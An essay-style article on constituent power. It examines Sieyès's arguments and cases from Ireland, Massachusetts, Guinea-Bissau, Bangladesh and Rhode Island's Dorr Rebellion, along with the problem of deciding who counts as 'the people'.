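# Constituent power and the revolutionary rejection of inherited constitutions

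## What is constituent power?

Constituent power is the authority of a people to make a constitution and, on some accounts, to discard it and make another whenever they choose. The phrase comes from the French *pouvoir constituant*, which Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a clergyman and political writer, popularized during the revolution of 1789. The concept explains where a constitution gets its authority, which cannot come from a court, a parliament or a president because they hold their own power under the constitution.

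A constitution here means the set of rules that establishes the institutions of a state, divides power among them and limits what each may do. Most countries, though not the United Kingdom, write these rules in a single document and make it harder to change than ordinary law. Any authority that such rules create and limit is a constituted power. Lucia Rubinelli, a historian of constituent power, points out in her introduction to *Constituent power and its institutions* (2021), by Colón-Ríos, Hausteiner and colleagues, that supreme courts and soviets are both constituted powers because neither set itself up.

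The legal theorist Loughlin argues in *On constituent power* (2017) that the idea rests on the assumptions that political authority comes ultimately from "the people" and that a constitution is a document somebody makes. Both assumptions are modern. If authority comes from God through a king, or if a constitution develops gradually out of custom, the constitution has no popular author.

### Law, amendment and replacement in Ireland

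The Irish parliament makes ordinary law by majority vote, but amending the constitution takes more steps. Under Article 46, a proposal must start as a bill in the Dáil, the lower house, then pass both houses, win a referendum and receive the president's signature. Ireland has amended its constitution 32 times since 1937, nearly always by this route. Voters decided most of these changes, but they did so using a power the constitution gave them, so an Irish amendment is an exercise of constituted power.

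The constitution itself came about differently. Ireland already had one, the Free State constitution of 1922, and by the 1930s it was very easy to amend. Its drafters had allowed parliament to change it without a referendum for eight years. In 1929 parliament used that permission to extend the permission to sixteen years, and the Supreme Court upheld the move in 1934. Éamon de Valera, who headed the government, could probably have gone on rewriting the document with ordinary majorities. He held instead that only the people themselves, or a constituent assembly that they had elected, could enact a constitution. (A constituent assembly is a body chosen to draft or adopt one, as distinct from an ordinary legislature.)

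On 1 July 1937 de Valera's government held a plebiscite, a yes-or-no vote of the whole electorate, on a new constitution. It passed by 685,105 votes to 526,945 and replaced the 1922 constitution at the end of that year. The *Constitution of Ireland* (1937) still carries the heading "Enacted by the People 1st July, 1937". De Valera held that the new constitution drew its authority from that vote and not from the old constitution. In *Populist constitutionalism and constituent power*, the Irish scholar Doyle (2019) finds the concept of constituent power helpful in this kind of case because it offers an explanation of how people can make a constitution when no existing law authorises them to. In 1937, however, the people only answered one question about a text that politicians had written, and 43.5% of them answered no.

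### Sovereignty, resistance and the power to amend

Writers often conflate constituent power with sovereignty, which means supreme authority in general. A king, a parliament or a people can be sovereign without setting up any institutions, whereas constituent power is only the power to set them up. Rubinelli reports that Sieyès deliberately kept the two apart because he thought sovereignty implied an absolute power that any holder, including the people, could abuse. In *Constituent Power*, the political theorist Kalyvas adopts Loughlin's distinction between "power to" (constituent power) and "power over" (sovereignty).

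The difference matters in practice. Suppose a crowd wants to overrule parliament on a tax. Someone who believes in a permanently active popular sovereign might allow this if the crowd really is the people. Constituent power allows the people to write a new constitution, but under the existing one parliament decides the tax. Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who did most to revive the idea of constituent power in the twentieth century, did not respect this distinction. He took constituent power to be a sovereign will that stands behind every constitution.

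The right to resist a wrongful ruler is an older idea than constituent power, and John Locke gave it its best-known English form. It applies only when a ruler has broken the law or turned on the people he was supposed to protect, and the people may exercise it by simply putting a better man in the same office under the same rules. Constituent power, at least as Sieyès understood it, does not require wrongdoing. A people could use it against a government that has behaved perfectly well, because they have thought of a better arrangement. The American Declaration of Independence combines the two. Its signers claimed a right to "alter or abolish" a government that has become destructive of its proper ends, which is resistance, and then a right "to institute new Government", which is constitution-making.

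The amending power is the hardest of the three to keep separate, because amending a constitution does change it. French lawyers call it *derived* constituent power and reserve *original* constituent power for the founding act. Pasquale Pasquino, in the collection by Colón-Ríos and colleagues, classes the derived kind as a constituted power, since the constitution specifies who holds it and how it must be exercised. He thinks that courts also exercise a little of it. His example is an Italian ruling of January 1996. The constitution had left open whether the Senate could vote out a single minister, and the constitutional court decided that it could. In Pasquino's view, the judges thereby wrote a small extension of the constitution.

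If the amending power is only a derived power, it may have limits. The Colombian Constitutional Court drew this conclusion in 2003, holding that the power of constitutional reform, even when it includes a referendum, comes from the constitution and therefore cannot replace it. The court later applied the same reasoning to a referendum on whether to call a constituent assembly, holding that voters who act under constitutional rules act as an organ of the state. Joel Colón-Ríos objects that such a vote would authorise an assembly to replace the entire constitutional order, and that the legality of the summons is a poor reason to deny that the people are exercising constituent power. He seems right. The voters are the same people whether or not a statute governs how they vote, and a rule that disqualifies every orderly vote would leave constituent power to those who act without any rules. Courts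 also disagree on the question, as the French Constitutional Council had already declined to take the Colombian approach in 1962.

### Revolutions and coups

For constitutional purposes, a revolution is a change of the constitutional order by means that the old order does not permit. In ordinary usage, the word also implies that large numbers of people take part. A coup is the sudden, unlawful capture of a state's top offices by a small group, usually soldiers or others already inside the state. The two overlap, since the leaders of a coup may go on to impose a new constitution.

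Both can claim the people's authority because neither can claim legal authority. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal theorist, described law as a chain in which each rule gets its validity from a higher one. The chain ends at a founding norm that no higher norm authorises, and Kelsen thought lawyers can only presuppose it. Anyone who has broken the old chain needs a starting point for a new one, and in modern politics that is nearly always the people. Revolutionary assemblies have appealed to the people, and so did Napoleon, who, as Loughlin recalls, announced in 1804 that he *was* the constituent power.

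Guinea-Bissau is a current example. Soldiers took power there on 26 November 2025, while officials were still counting the votes in a presidential election. According to allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Constitutional Referendum* (2026), they then destroyed ballots and detained opposition leaders. On 30 August 2026 the junta put a new constitution to a popular vote, and the electoral commission reported 70% in favour on a turnout above 50%. Opposition leaders, who had called for a boycott, dispute the turnout and, according to allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Referendum Tests Democratic Future* (2026), deny that institutions created by a coup had any mandate to rewrite the constitution. Although the reported majority is much larger than de Valera's in 1937, a percentage alone cannot show that a people has acted.

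### Massachusetts, 1776 to 1780

Scholars disagree about how far back the idea goes. Loughlin finds its main source in Calvinist jurists who distinguished the personal sovereignty of a ruler from the "real" sovereignty of the people. Niesen (2020), in *Extinguishing the Burning Embers*, sides with Rubinelli against the habit of reading constituent power into Aristotle or Machiavelli, who had no such term. Massachusetts is a safer case than most because, a decade before Sieyès, its townspeople argued over who may write the rules for those who govern, which is the central question of his concept.

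Royal government had broken down in Massachusetts in 1774, and from 1775 the colony ran on its old charter of 1691, with the governor treated as absent. In September 1776 the legislature asked the towns for permission to draw up a constitution. Nine towns objected that a legislature was the wrong body to do this, and an encyclopedia entry, *Concord Town Meeting Resolutions (October 21, 1776)*, credits Concord with being the first to call for a convention as the only proper body. The Founders' Constitution prints the town's reasons as *Concord Town Meeting Resolutions*. Concord argued that a constitution exists to secure people's rights against those who govern, and that whoever makes a constitution can also alter it, so a constitution that the legislature can alter is "no Security at all". The town wanted a convention of delegates, chosen by all free inhabitants aged twenty-one and over,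 which would publish its draft and adjourn while people considered it.

The middle step is open to dispute, since a legislature might write a constitution that includes a rule barring the legislature from changing it. But the next legislature could reasonably ask why it should obey a rule that its predecessor made by ordinary vote, and Concord's procedure provides an answer.

The legislature went ahead anyway, with its two houses sitting together from June 1777, and in 1778 it sent a draft to the towns, which overwhelmingly rejected it. The vote was not clearly a judgment on letting the legislature write the constitution. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 8* lists the lack of a bill of rights and the absence of many voters on military service among the reasons for the defeat, and notes that only "a few towns" insisted on a special convention. Some towns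 objected to the limits on who could vote. Sutton protested that the draft excluded Black men "tho they are free and men of property", as quoted in a history of the state's elections by the Secretary of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts.

In February 1779 the Massachusetts legislature asked the towns again. More than two-thirds replied, and a large majority of the inhabitants in those towns wanted specially authorised delegates to write a new constitution. For this election the state dropped its property qualification and let every free man aged twenty-one or over vote. By Taylor's count in *Construction of the Massachusetts Constitution* (1980), the towns chose 311 delegates, 43 of whom also sat in the legislature. John Adams wrote nearly all of the first draft. He left out an amendment procedure, so the convention had to add one.

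On 2 September 1779, the day after the convention opened, 251 delegates voted. By the following February, Taylor found, only about 35 were voting on disputed clauses. One critic, Joseph Hawley, called it scandalous that the convention had set no quorum. The problem he raised was far less serious because the delegates could not enact what they wrote.

The draft Massachusetts constitution went to the town meetings, and approval required a two-thirds majority of free men aged twenty-one and over. The convention asked the towns to debate the text clause by clause and point out their objections, according to Samuel Eliot Morison's 1917 history, quoted in Boston 1775's *How Massachusetts Got Its Constitution* (2014). Mass Moments' *Massachusetts Approves State Constitution* reports that about 16,000 men voted. The convention itself decided whether the towns' comments amounted to approval. In its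 broadside of 16 June 1780, *State of Massachusetts-Bay*, it declared the text to be the constitution "established by and for the inhabitants". The constitution took effect on 25 October.

Pennsylvania and Delaware had already used special conventions in 1776, but neither had asked voters to approve the result. Massachusetts held a convention and also put its draft to the voters. In *The American tradition of constituent power*, Partlett (2017) considers this the best example of an American understanding in which a people can never hand all its power to an assembly, so delegates only propose a constitution and the people decide whether to adopt it. The French assemblies of the 1790s, by contrast, drafted constitutions while also governing the country. Massachusetts also shows that a people can exercise constituent power without first breaking the law, since the existing legislature called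 the convention.

### What the definition leaves open

Concord's premise was that whoever makes a constitution can alter it. If the people make the constitution, it seems to follow that they may replace it at any time, whether or not they use the procedure it lays down. Sieyès thought so. François Guizot, a French politician of the following generation, thought the doctrine insane. In an 1842 speech to parliament, quoted by Kalyvas, he said that beyond the established powers there was "nothing but usurpation and revolution". The example of Massachusetts doesn't settle the question, because its 1780 constitution is still in force after more than a hundred amendments, as one would expect whether the power had lapsed or nobody had cared to use it.

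It is also unclear who holds the power. The 16,000 voters of 1780 included no women and no slaves, and all of them are now dead. Doyle doubts that "the people" is a single entity that persists through time, and thinks that treating it as one helps populists.

It can also be hard to tell when a people has used its constituent power, and Bangladesh is now divided over this question. In February 2026, eighteen months after an uprising toppled the government, about 69% of those voting in a referendum backed a package of constitutional reforms, which a special council of newly elected members of parliament was to carry out. The party that won the parliamentary election on the same day refuses to sit as that council. According to an opinion article in Bangladesh Chronicle, *The Challenges and Imperatives of Constitutional Reform in Bangladesh* (2026), the party maintains that an unelected interim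 government could not create such a body by decree, and that change must go through parliament under the existing rules. Its opponents answer that the people have already decided.

The remaining dispute is whether founders can end constituent power. They can forbid the replacement of their constitution, and they might also make replacing it impossible in practice. If constituent power is only the ability to overturn a constitution, making that impossible would end it. If it is a right, people could still hold it without any chance of using it, and later generations would then have a complaint against the founders even if they had been governed well.

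## How did Sieyès argue that a nation can always remake its constitution?

Louis XVI, short of money, agreed in 1788 to summon the Estates-General, an assembly that had last met in 1614. It represented three orders: the clergy, the nobility and the Third Estate, which was everyone else. In September the Paris Parlement, a high court full of nobles, declared that the assembly must keep its ancient form. Each order would deliberate separately and cast one vote, so the clergy and the nobility could outvote the Third Estate by two to one. Many commoners wanted a count by head instead, with as many deputies for the Third Estate as for the other two orders together. Sieyès thought this was little better, because he put the privileged at about 200,000 people in a nation of some 26 million, and equal numbers of deputies would still let them cancel out everyone else's votes.

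The privileged orders said that France already had a constitution, which divided citizens into orders of equal influence. Sieyès answered them in *What Is the Third Estate?*, a pamphlet that circulated from January 1789 and opens the English collection *Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès* (2014). He doubted that France had a constitution, but argued in the fifth chapter that having one would make no difference, because a nation may change any constitution it has.

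### Three periods and the limits of delegation

Sieyès imagines a political society forming in three periods. In the first, isolated individuals decide to unite, and that decision alone makes them a nation with all the rights a nation can have. In the second, they act together, discussing their common needs and agreeing how to meet them. Power now belongs to the community, and no member has any alone. By the third, they are too numerous and scattered to meet, so they put a few of their number in charge of part of the common business, which Sieyès calls government by proxy.

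For Sieyès, a constitution is the set of rules that a community gives its proxies. It organises them so that they can do their work and restrains them so that they can't turn on the people who appointed them. The proxies hold their power in trust, and Sieyès thinks it would be self-contradictory for them to change the limits of that trust. He calls constitutional laws "fundamental" only in the sense that the bodies they create cannot change them, though the nation can.

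Sieyès's premise is that all government power is delegated, which a king who claimed his crown from God would reject. Even someone who accepts the premise may doubt that it is contradictory for delegates to change the terms of their delegation. An employer can tell an agent to revise the terms of the job, and the Irish constitution of 1922 similarly let parliament amend it alone for a time. Parliament then extended that period, which suggests that such a grant is unwise, though it is coherent. Sieyès concedes that such a grant is possible later in the chapter, where he says that a nation may give its ordinary representatives a special mandate to make a constitution. His argument therefore supports only a weaker rule, that delegates cannot alter the terms of their delegation without permission. This was enough for his immediate purpose of denying the Estates-General any right to decide its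 own composition.

The rule does not prove that the nation itself is free to remake its constitution. A nation might have obligations under the constitution it has made, just as employers have obligations. Sieyès gives four arguments that it has none.

### No earlier authority

Sieyès argues that a constitution cannot bind the nation itself, because nobody had the authority to impose it. Somebody would have had to tell a crowd of individuals that they could become a nation only on certain conditions. He sets aside "brigandage or domination" because he is discussing only legitimate societies, which people join voluntarily.

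Sieyès is making a claim about right, and a conqueror's success gives him no right to dictate a constitution for ever. The fact that French kings put much of the country together by war, marriage and inheritance therefore does little to weaken his argument. A more serious difficulty is his premise that the nation exists before any institutions. Bashkina (2021), in *Abbé Sieyès*, points out that the same pamphlet also defines a nation as a body of associates living under a common law and represented by the same legislature. By that definition, a crowd without a legislature is not yet a nation, so Sieyès's argument would not apply to it.

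Even if the premise is granted, the argument shows only that outsiders can't bind the nation, not that the nation can't bind itself. The only thing Sieyès places above the nation is natural law, and in an essay of 1793 he writes of a "natural law of contractual fidelity". If natural law requires people to keep their agreements, a nation would have to keep any promise it had made to somebody.

### A contract with oneself

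Sieyès argues that a constitution cannot bind the nation that makes it. A nation can make agreements that bind its members and officials, but when it promises to obey its own constitution, it is both parties to the agreement. "What is a contract with oneself?" Sieyès asks. The two parties to any contract can agree to cancel it, and since both parties here are the same will, the nation can cancel the contract at any time.

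Sieyès's argument works only if the nation that made the constitution and the nation that wants to discard it are the same party, which is doubtful when everyone who belonged to the first is dead. If they are two parties, the founders made no contract with themselves or with their successors, who were not there to agree to one. The successors are still free, though not for the reason Sieyès gives. However, they can no longer claim to be the author taking back its own work.

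Sieyès's argument also assumes that the nation is a single party at any given moment, and I think this assumption is a more serious problem. Suppose a hundred settlers found a town. Ten of them belong to a minority church, and they join only because everyone promises that the majority will never tax one church to support another. Years later, the other ninety vote to drop the rule. They made the promise to the ten, so they would be wrong to say that they are releasing themselves from a contract with themselves.

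Sieyès could answer that the common will is the opinion of the majority, so the ninety are the town. He defends this view in his *Reasoned Exposition of the Rights of Man and Citizen*, which he presented to the National Assembly in July 1789. People join a society unanimously, and anyone who wants the society also wants the means of running it. Since millions of people will never agree on the means, everyone accepts in advance that the majority will choose. This is a reasonable case for majority rule, but it rests on what people accepted when they joined, and the ten settlers accepted majority rule with an exception. Sieyès still needs to explain why nobody could join on those terms.

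In *What Is the Third Estate?*, Sieyès reasons that a nation cannot decree that a minority is the majority. He says that counting 200,000 privileged people as two-thirds of a nation of 26 million is like claiming that two and two make five. This is a good reply to the three orders, but it is much less persuasive against a rule that treats all voters alike and requires a supermajority, such as the two-thirds that Massachusetts required for its constitution in 1780.

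The claim that a nation may always change its mind also doesn't establish the much larger claim that "any procedure is adequate" for doing so. A woman can revoke her will at any time, but the law may still require her to sign the new one in front of witnesses. Otherwise her nephew could produce a letter and say that she had changed her mind. The requirement leaves her free to change her will and protects her from people who would pretend to speak for her.

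### The tyrant's momentary success

Sieyès argues that even if a nation could bind itself, it must not. A tyrant who gained power for a moment could give the people a constitution whose procedural rules left them no lawful way to express their will, and so no way to get rid of him. Nations face many dangers, he writes, and can never have too many ways of making their will known.

Unlike the previous two, this argument is about risk, and its force depends on how large the risk is. The junta in Guinea-Bissau could have added a clause to its new constitution forbidding any change for fifty years. It is hard to believe that such a clause would bind anyone, and Sieyès can explain why. But his doctrine also helps soldiers who seize power. The junta broke the old constitution and now presents a referendum as the people's decision. If any procedure is adequate, the junta's opponents can't object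 that the soldiers destroyed ballots from the earlier election or had no authority to call the vote. They can only deny that the people willed the result, and to prove this they would need a procedure that both sides accept.

Which danger is worse depends largely on how hard the rules are to satisfy. If a determined majority can complete the procedure in a few years, no one is trapped. Sieyès therefore has a strong case against clauses that nobody may ever amend, a fairly strong one against thresholds that no reform could reach, and only a weak one against amendment procedures in general.

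### A judge outside the dispute

Sieyès argued that only the nation can settle a dispute about the legislature itself, because the judge has to stand outside the constitution and only the nation does. Courts decide quarrels between citizens, and two branches of the executive that meet an unforeseen difficulty can go to the legislature. But no body set up by the constitution can decide a dispute about the legislature, since that body's own right to decide is part of the dispute.

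The deputies to the Estates-General, for example, could not have voted on whether to vote by order or by head without first settling that question. The clergy and nobility would win a vote by order, while the Third Estate might win a vote by head if it had enough deputies.

Sieyès found a second case in England. George III became insane in November 1788, and the prime minister, Pitt, wanted Parliament to appoint the Prince of Wales as regent with restricted powers. Fox, who led the opposition, held that the prince became regent automatically, with full powers. Sieyès thought both were wrong. He argued that English law had no answer, and that Parliament couldn't supply one because an act needed the consent of the king, who could not give it. He thought the nation should have appointed special representatives to decide. The king recovered in February 1789 and the question lapsed.

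In both cases the argument seems sound. Sieyès goes too far when he adds that a constitution would cease to exist at the slightest difficulty between its parts if the nation were not independent of it. Conflicts between institutions are constant, and most constitutions provide some way to resolve them. When people disputed the Irish parliament's extension of its own amending power, the Supreme Court ruled on it, and the state carried on. A court cannot credibly settle every dispute, least of all one about its own authority, so there may always be some question that only the people can answer, but that doesn't show that they are free of the constitution on all other questions.

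### Extraordinary representatives

A nation of 26 million people cannot gather in one place, so Sieyès wants it to elect extraordinary representatives with a special mandate to make or change the constitution, after which they would disband. He locates the nation in France's 40,000 parishes. Each group of twenty or thirty parishes would form a district and elect a first set of deputies, the districts would combine into provinces, and the provinces would send the final representatives to the capital. Sieyès holds that anyone able to call such an election may do so. The king is best placed to call it, but he has no right to decide the outcome.

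Existing rules do not limit these representatives. They meet and debate as the whole nation would if it were small enough to assemble, and their common will has the same value as the nation's. Sieyès thinks they need few safeguards because they have one task and a short time to do it. But he adds that they should not sit in the legislature they design, in case they favour a body they are about to join. Concord had wanted a separate convention for a similar reason. Unlike the Massachusetts convention, these representatives would not have to send their draft to the voters.

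Sieyès writes of the nation's will, "Here reality is everything, the form is nothing", yet a page or two later he lays out parishes, districts and provinces. Laquièze (2005), in *La réception de Sieyès par la doctrine publiciste française*, quotes a pamphlet of July 1789 in which Sieyès admits that the national will, although independent of every form, has to take one to be heard. Someone must draw the districts and decide who votes in them. Sieyès would have excluded the privileged for as long as they kept their privileges, and in July 1789 he also denied the vote to women, "at least at present", and to anyone who contributed nothing to the upkeep of the state. Those choices have to be made before the nation can express its will, and they affect the outcome.

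On 17 June 1789 the deputies of the Third Estate, joined by a few of the lower clergy, voted 490 to 90 to call themselves the National Assembly. They then wrote a constitution while also passing laws. Sieyès saw that this body fell short of his own standard. In the *Reasoned Exposition* he proposed that its constitution should bind only provisionally, until a new body elected for the purpose had approved it. The Assembly finished its constitution in 1791 without calling such a body. Édouard Laboulaye, a nineteenth-century French jurist whom Laquièze discusses, blamed Sieyès for confusing constitution-making with legislation. This is a little unfair, because Sieyès had proposed a remedy. But he had also supplied the argument that let the Assembly do without it.

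### Why deputies should not carry instructions

Sieyès opposed letting voters tell their representatives exactly how to vote in *Vues sur les moyens d'exécution*, another pamphlet of 1789, which Laquièze quotes. He argued that a common will appears only if the deputies are free to listen, bargain and change their minds, so the community must trust them to will on its behalf. If three districts each sent a deputy with orders to support a different plan, none of them could give way, whatever he heard from the other two, and they would reach no decision.

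Sieyès also rejected direct votes. In September 1789, when the Assembly debated whether the king should have a veto over laws, he told it that the people "cannot speak, cannot act other than through their representatives" (quoted in Bashkina). Six years later he was still arguing against the idea that people should delegate only what they cannot do themselves. He said that a man who has to send a letter to Bordeaux is no freer if he carries it there himself than if he uses the post.

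Scholars disagree about how much control this left to voters. Laquièze holds that Sieyès always allowed them to supervise their deputies and to dismiss those who failed in their task. He cites the historian Colette Clavreul, who argues that Sieyès supported binding instructions, and notes that Paul Bastid, who wrote the standard French study, took the opposite view. Clavreul's claim is hard to reconcile with the *Vues*, which describes using deputies merely to carry votes as a mistake that communities learn to abandon. A power to dismiss deputies afterwards fits the texts better.

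Sieyès held that no rule can limit the nation, but also that the nation can speak only through an assembly. In practice, this means that no rule can limit the assembly. Adhémar Esmein, a French constitutional lawyer quoted by Laquièze, complained that Sieyès had made revolutionary action legitimate and almost permanent.

### An unbounded will or a limited act

Kalyvas finds the same weakness in the theory. In his reading, Sieyès turned constituent power into the will of a single, homogeneous nation in a state of nature, and described that will as both free of all law and always legal. Because the nation appears only through its representatives, they inherit this freedom. Kalyvas sees the results in the assembly of 1789, which authorised itself, and in the Convention elected in 1792. He also thinks Sieyès pushed aside Condorcet's more democratic theory and opened the way to rulers like Louis-Napoléon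 Bonaparte, who held plebiscites from above and called the results the nation's will.

Rubinelli reads Sieyès in almost the opposite way. In *Sieyès and the French Revolution* (2020), she builds on his distrust of sovereignty to argue that he left the people only the power to authorise elected representatives to make a constitution. Once the constitution is in force, the people's power recedes and the institutions govern within the limits the people approved, so nobody has unlimited authority at any stage.

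The division extends well beyond these two scholars. Rubinelli's *Taming Sovereignty* reports that political theorists tend to see Sieyès as a radical defender of direct popular power, whereas historians of political thought associate him with representation and a hierarchy of laws. She also describes how French jurists later used the idea of constituent power. After the monarchy returned in 1814, Jean-Denis Lanjuinais used it to argue that the king held only delegated power, within limits that only the people could change. After the revolution of 1830 put Louis-Philippe on the throne, other jurists used it against a parliament that claimed the right to rewrite the constitution by itself. These examples show that constituent power can be used to restrain governments, but they are only indirect evidence of what Sieyès meant in 1789.

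Rubinelli is probably right about Sieyès's purpose. Even in *What Is the Third Estate?*, the extraordinary representatives receive special powers for one task and not the whole of the national will. But his four arguments allow much more than he wanted. If a nation can never waive its right to will, nothing obliges it to stop using its constituent power once the constitution is in force, and Sieyès gave it no reason to limit that use. The people may leave the power unused for a century or use it again the next morning. Kalyvas is right that a leader could exploit this.

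### The constitutional jury of 1795

In the summer of 1795, after the Terror, the Convention was writing another constitution. Sieyès told it on 20 July that unlimited power was "a political monster" and that the French people had never possessed it. He thought the French had taken their idea of sovereignty from their kings and, out of patriotic pride, made the people's sovereignty even greater. People who form a society, he argued, pool only as much power as they need to protect each person's rights. He called a state that claimed more a *ré-totale*, a pun on *république*.

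This was less of a reversal than it seems. In 1789 he had already placed natural law above the nation and said that people unite to protect their liberty. A nation can be free to choose any procedure for making its constitution and still have no right to use it to establish a tyranny.

His proposal for a constitutional jury marks a bigger change. He told the Convention on 5 August that laws that depend on good will alone are like a house resting on the shoulders of the people who live in it. The jury would be a representative body with three-twentieths as many members as the legislature. It would hear complaints that the legislative councils or the electoral assemblies had broken the constitution, consider improvements to the text, and give citizens a remedy in grave cases where the law had failed to protect them. Either legislative council could bring a complaint against the other, and a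 minority within a council could bring one against its majority. Ordinary courts would continue to deal with citizens and lower officials.

He also proposed a fixed procedure for revising the constitution, which Laquièze sets out. The jury would propose changes. The primary assemblies, where citizens met to vote, would decide whether to delegate constituent power to the Council of Elders, the upper house. The Elders could then accept or refuse each proposal, but could not amend it or substitute their own.

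In 1789, the draft declaration at the end of the *Reasoned Exposition* said that a people always has the right to review and reform its constitution, and recommended doing so at fixed dates. Sieyès suggested every thirty-three years, which he took to be the average length of a human life, so that each citizen could hope to consent to the constitution once. By 1795 he no longer wanted fixed dates. Laquièze quotes him as saying that a constitution should not announce the times of its own destruction, that the phoenix reborn from its ashes is a fantasy, and that the periodic return of a Convention could be a real calamity.

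The Convention rejected the jury, but Sieyès revived the idea in 1799 as a "college of conservators", after the coup he had helped to plan. In his 1795 scheme, he conceded a good deal to his critics. He had insisted in 1789 that a body created by the constitution could not judge a dispute about the constitution, and the jury would have been such a body. He had also said that a nation must never tie its will to a fixed procedure, but his scheme set one out and gave the nation only one step in it.

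Sieyès did not concede that a nation can lose its right to start again. Laquièze thinks that from 1795 Sieyès hoped the original, unlimited power would disappear behind the power of revision, but in the passage about the phoenix Sieyès argues only against inviting a total replacement, not against a nation's right to one. Under his scheme, voters could block a revision but could not propose one. If the jury refused to propose what they wanted, they would have had to go outside the constitution to get it, and by the arguments of 1789 they would have had the right to do so.

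## Who are "the people", and can they act before anyone has organised them?

A group can make a decision only under rules that settle who belongs to it and what counts as its decision. This creates a paradox for a people making a constitution, because the constitution contains those rules and, in the theory of constituent power, the rules get their authority from the people. The people therefore have no rules of their own for making their first decision. Either they cannot make it, or somebody else supplies the rules and the result rests partly on an authority that did not come from the people.

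The paradox concerns authority. People who have never had a constitution can still meet in a field and vote by a show of hands, but nothing establishes that the right people came or that the vote binds those who stayed at home. Sieyès avoided the problem by assuming that the nation already existed in a state of nature.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau faced this problem more directly in *The Social Contract* (1762). He pointed out that majority rule is itself a convention, so people must have agreed to it unanimously at least once. He also wrote that the effect would have to become the cause, because people learn to care about the common good by living under good laws, yet they would need to care about it already in order to choose those laws.

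Rousseau's solution was a lawgiver, a person of exceptional intelligence who drafts the laws and holds no power under them. His example was Lycurgus, who in legend gave up the throne of Sparta before giving the city its laws. The lawgiver has no authority to use force, and his listeners cannot yet follow his reasons, so he tells them that the laws come from the gods. The people must still approve the laws in a free vote.

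The lawgiver may explain where a good draft comes from, but not why the vote on it has authority, because somebody must still decide who votes. People who approve a law because they think a god wrote it have also probably not judged it at all. John Adams drafted a constitution for Massachusetts without claiming divine help, and the towns were able to argue over its clauses, but they had been governing themselves for generations.

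### Voting on who may vote

Jennings (1956), a British lawyer who advised the governments of Ceylon and Pakistan, gave the best-known statement of the problem in *The Approach to Self-Government*. He remarked that letting the people decide sounds reasonable, but the people cannot decide until someone decides who the people are. In the Irish plebiscite of 1937, for example, the new constitution described the national territory as the whole island of Ireland, but only voters in the 26 counties of the Free State took part, because the British parliament had partitioned the island in 1920.

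Holding a vote on membership first does not settle who belongs to the people, because someone must already have decided who can vote. Suppose a town of 1,000 voters and a village of 300 disagree about whether the village belongs to the town's new state. In the town, 600 voters want to keep the village out and 400 want to include it, as do all the villagers. If only the town votes, the village stays out by 600 to 400. If everyone votes, the village comes in by 700 to 600. Each electorate confirms its own boundaries, so the town and village still need some way to choose between the two electorates. A second vote, on who should take part in the first, raises the same question, and so does a third. Rousseau's unanimous agreement doesn't end the regress either, since a group can always achieve unanimity by leaving out the people who disagree.

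Some philosophers have looked for a principle that would determine who can vote without putting that question to a vote. One popular principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision affects. But whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide and which options they consider. Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that, on this principle, virtually everyone in the world should have a vote on virtually everything. A narrower principle gives the vote to everyone who will have to obey the laws, which is a good argument against excluding women or the poor. It works less well for the village, because the dispute is over whether the villagers will have to obey the laws.

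In practice, officials usually decide who counts as "the people". Colón-Ríos, in the collection by Colón-Ríos and colleagues, observes that representatives often organise referendums and decide both what is asked and who can vote. Niesen makes a similar point about elections under the French constitutions of 1791 and 1793, which dealt at length with who could vote and how foreigners could become citizens. He therefore thinks an elector looks more like the holder of an office that the constitution created than a member of Sieyès's original nation.

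A vote can legitimately change who may vote later, as happened when many countries enfranchised women. But the first list of voters has to come from something other than a vote, such as custom, conquest or an old statute. Its authority can't come from the vote it makes possible, though there can be good and bad reasons for choosing a particular list.

### The signatures of 1776

In a 1976 talk at the University of Virginia, during the bicentenary of the American Declaration of Independence, the French philosopher Jacques Derrida found the same gap in the Declaration. The legal scholar Daniel Matthews explains Derrida's reading in *Declarations of Independence* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2013).

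The delegates in Philadelphia signed the Declaration of Independence in the name and by the authority of the "good people" they represented. Derrida asks whether they were describing a people that was already free or making it free by signing, much as a registrar makes a couple married by pronouncing them so. It is hard to believe that a free people existed before the Declaration announced its independence. But if the signing created that people, the delegates signed with the authority of a people that did not yet exist. Derrida writes that "the signature invents the signer", and he thinks the Declaration works because it leaves undecided which of the two the delegates were doing.

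The delegates had credentials from colonial assemblies and conventions, so they had some authority before they signed. But those bodies spoke for separate colonies, most of which had been part of the British empire when they were set up. The credentials show that somebody had authorised the delegates, but not that one independent people had done so.

### The Dorr Rebellion

The problem became practical in Rhode Island in 1841. Most American states had written new constitutions after independence, but Rhode Island kept the charter that Charles II had granted in 1663, which had no amendment procedure. The legislature decided who could vote. It required a man to own land worth at least $134 and, according to Zuber's *Rhode Island Constitution of 1842* (2022), added in 1822 that he must be white. As industry grew, fewer men owned land. The share of white men who could vote fell from nearly 80%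 in the revolutionary period to 40% by 1840, according to Providence College's *Dorr Rebellion Documentary Transcript* (2026).

Reformers repeatedly asked the legislature for a new constitution, without success. In 1841 they formed a suffrage association and held mass meetings in Newport and Providence. A committee appointed at these meetings called a People's Convention, though it had no legal authority to do so. The committee dropped the property requirement for voting, and supporters elected delegates at voluntary meetings in August, in which opponents took no part.

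Thomas Wilson Dorr, a Harvard-educated lawyer from one of the state's richest families, led the movement. The convention's draft gave the vote to white men who had lived in the state for a year. In a summary for Providence College, the constitutional historian Patrick Conley reports that Dorr argued strongly against the word "white" and lost, although the delegates agreed to hold a referendum on it later. The draft also gave growing industrial towns about 46% of the seats in the lower house, up from 30%. It declared that the people could "alter, reform or totally change" their government without the legislature's permission, which is close to what Sieyès had claimed for the nation.

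The convention put its draft, the People's Constitution, to a vote over three days from 27 December 1841. According to Conley, anyone who would be able to vote under the draft could vote on whether to adopt it. The draft therefore defined the electorate that approved it. Each voter signed his ballot and stated whether he was also qualified under the existing law. The organisers announced 13,944 votes in favour and 52 against. Supporters of the charter boycotted the vote.

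The reformers claimed that a majority of the state's adult men had voted yes, and also a majority of the men whom the charter government itself allowed to vote. The Barrington Preservation Society's *The Dorr Rebellion* puts the number of landowners among the yes votes at almost 5,000. If the reformers were right, nobody had to settle who should vote, because both electorates had given the same answer. But no neutral body ever checked the claim. When a member of the charter legislature proposed a committee to examine the votes, the lower house refused. Neither electorate included women or, under the legislature's rule of 1822, Black men.

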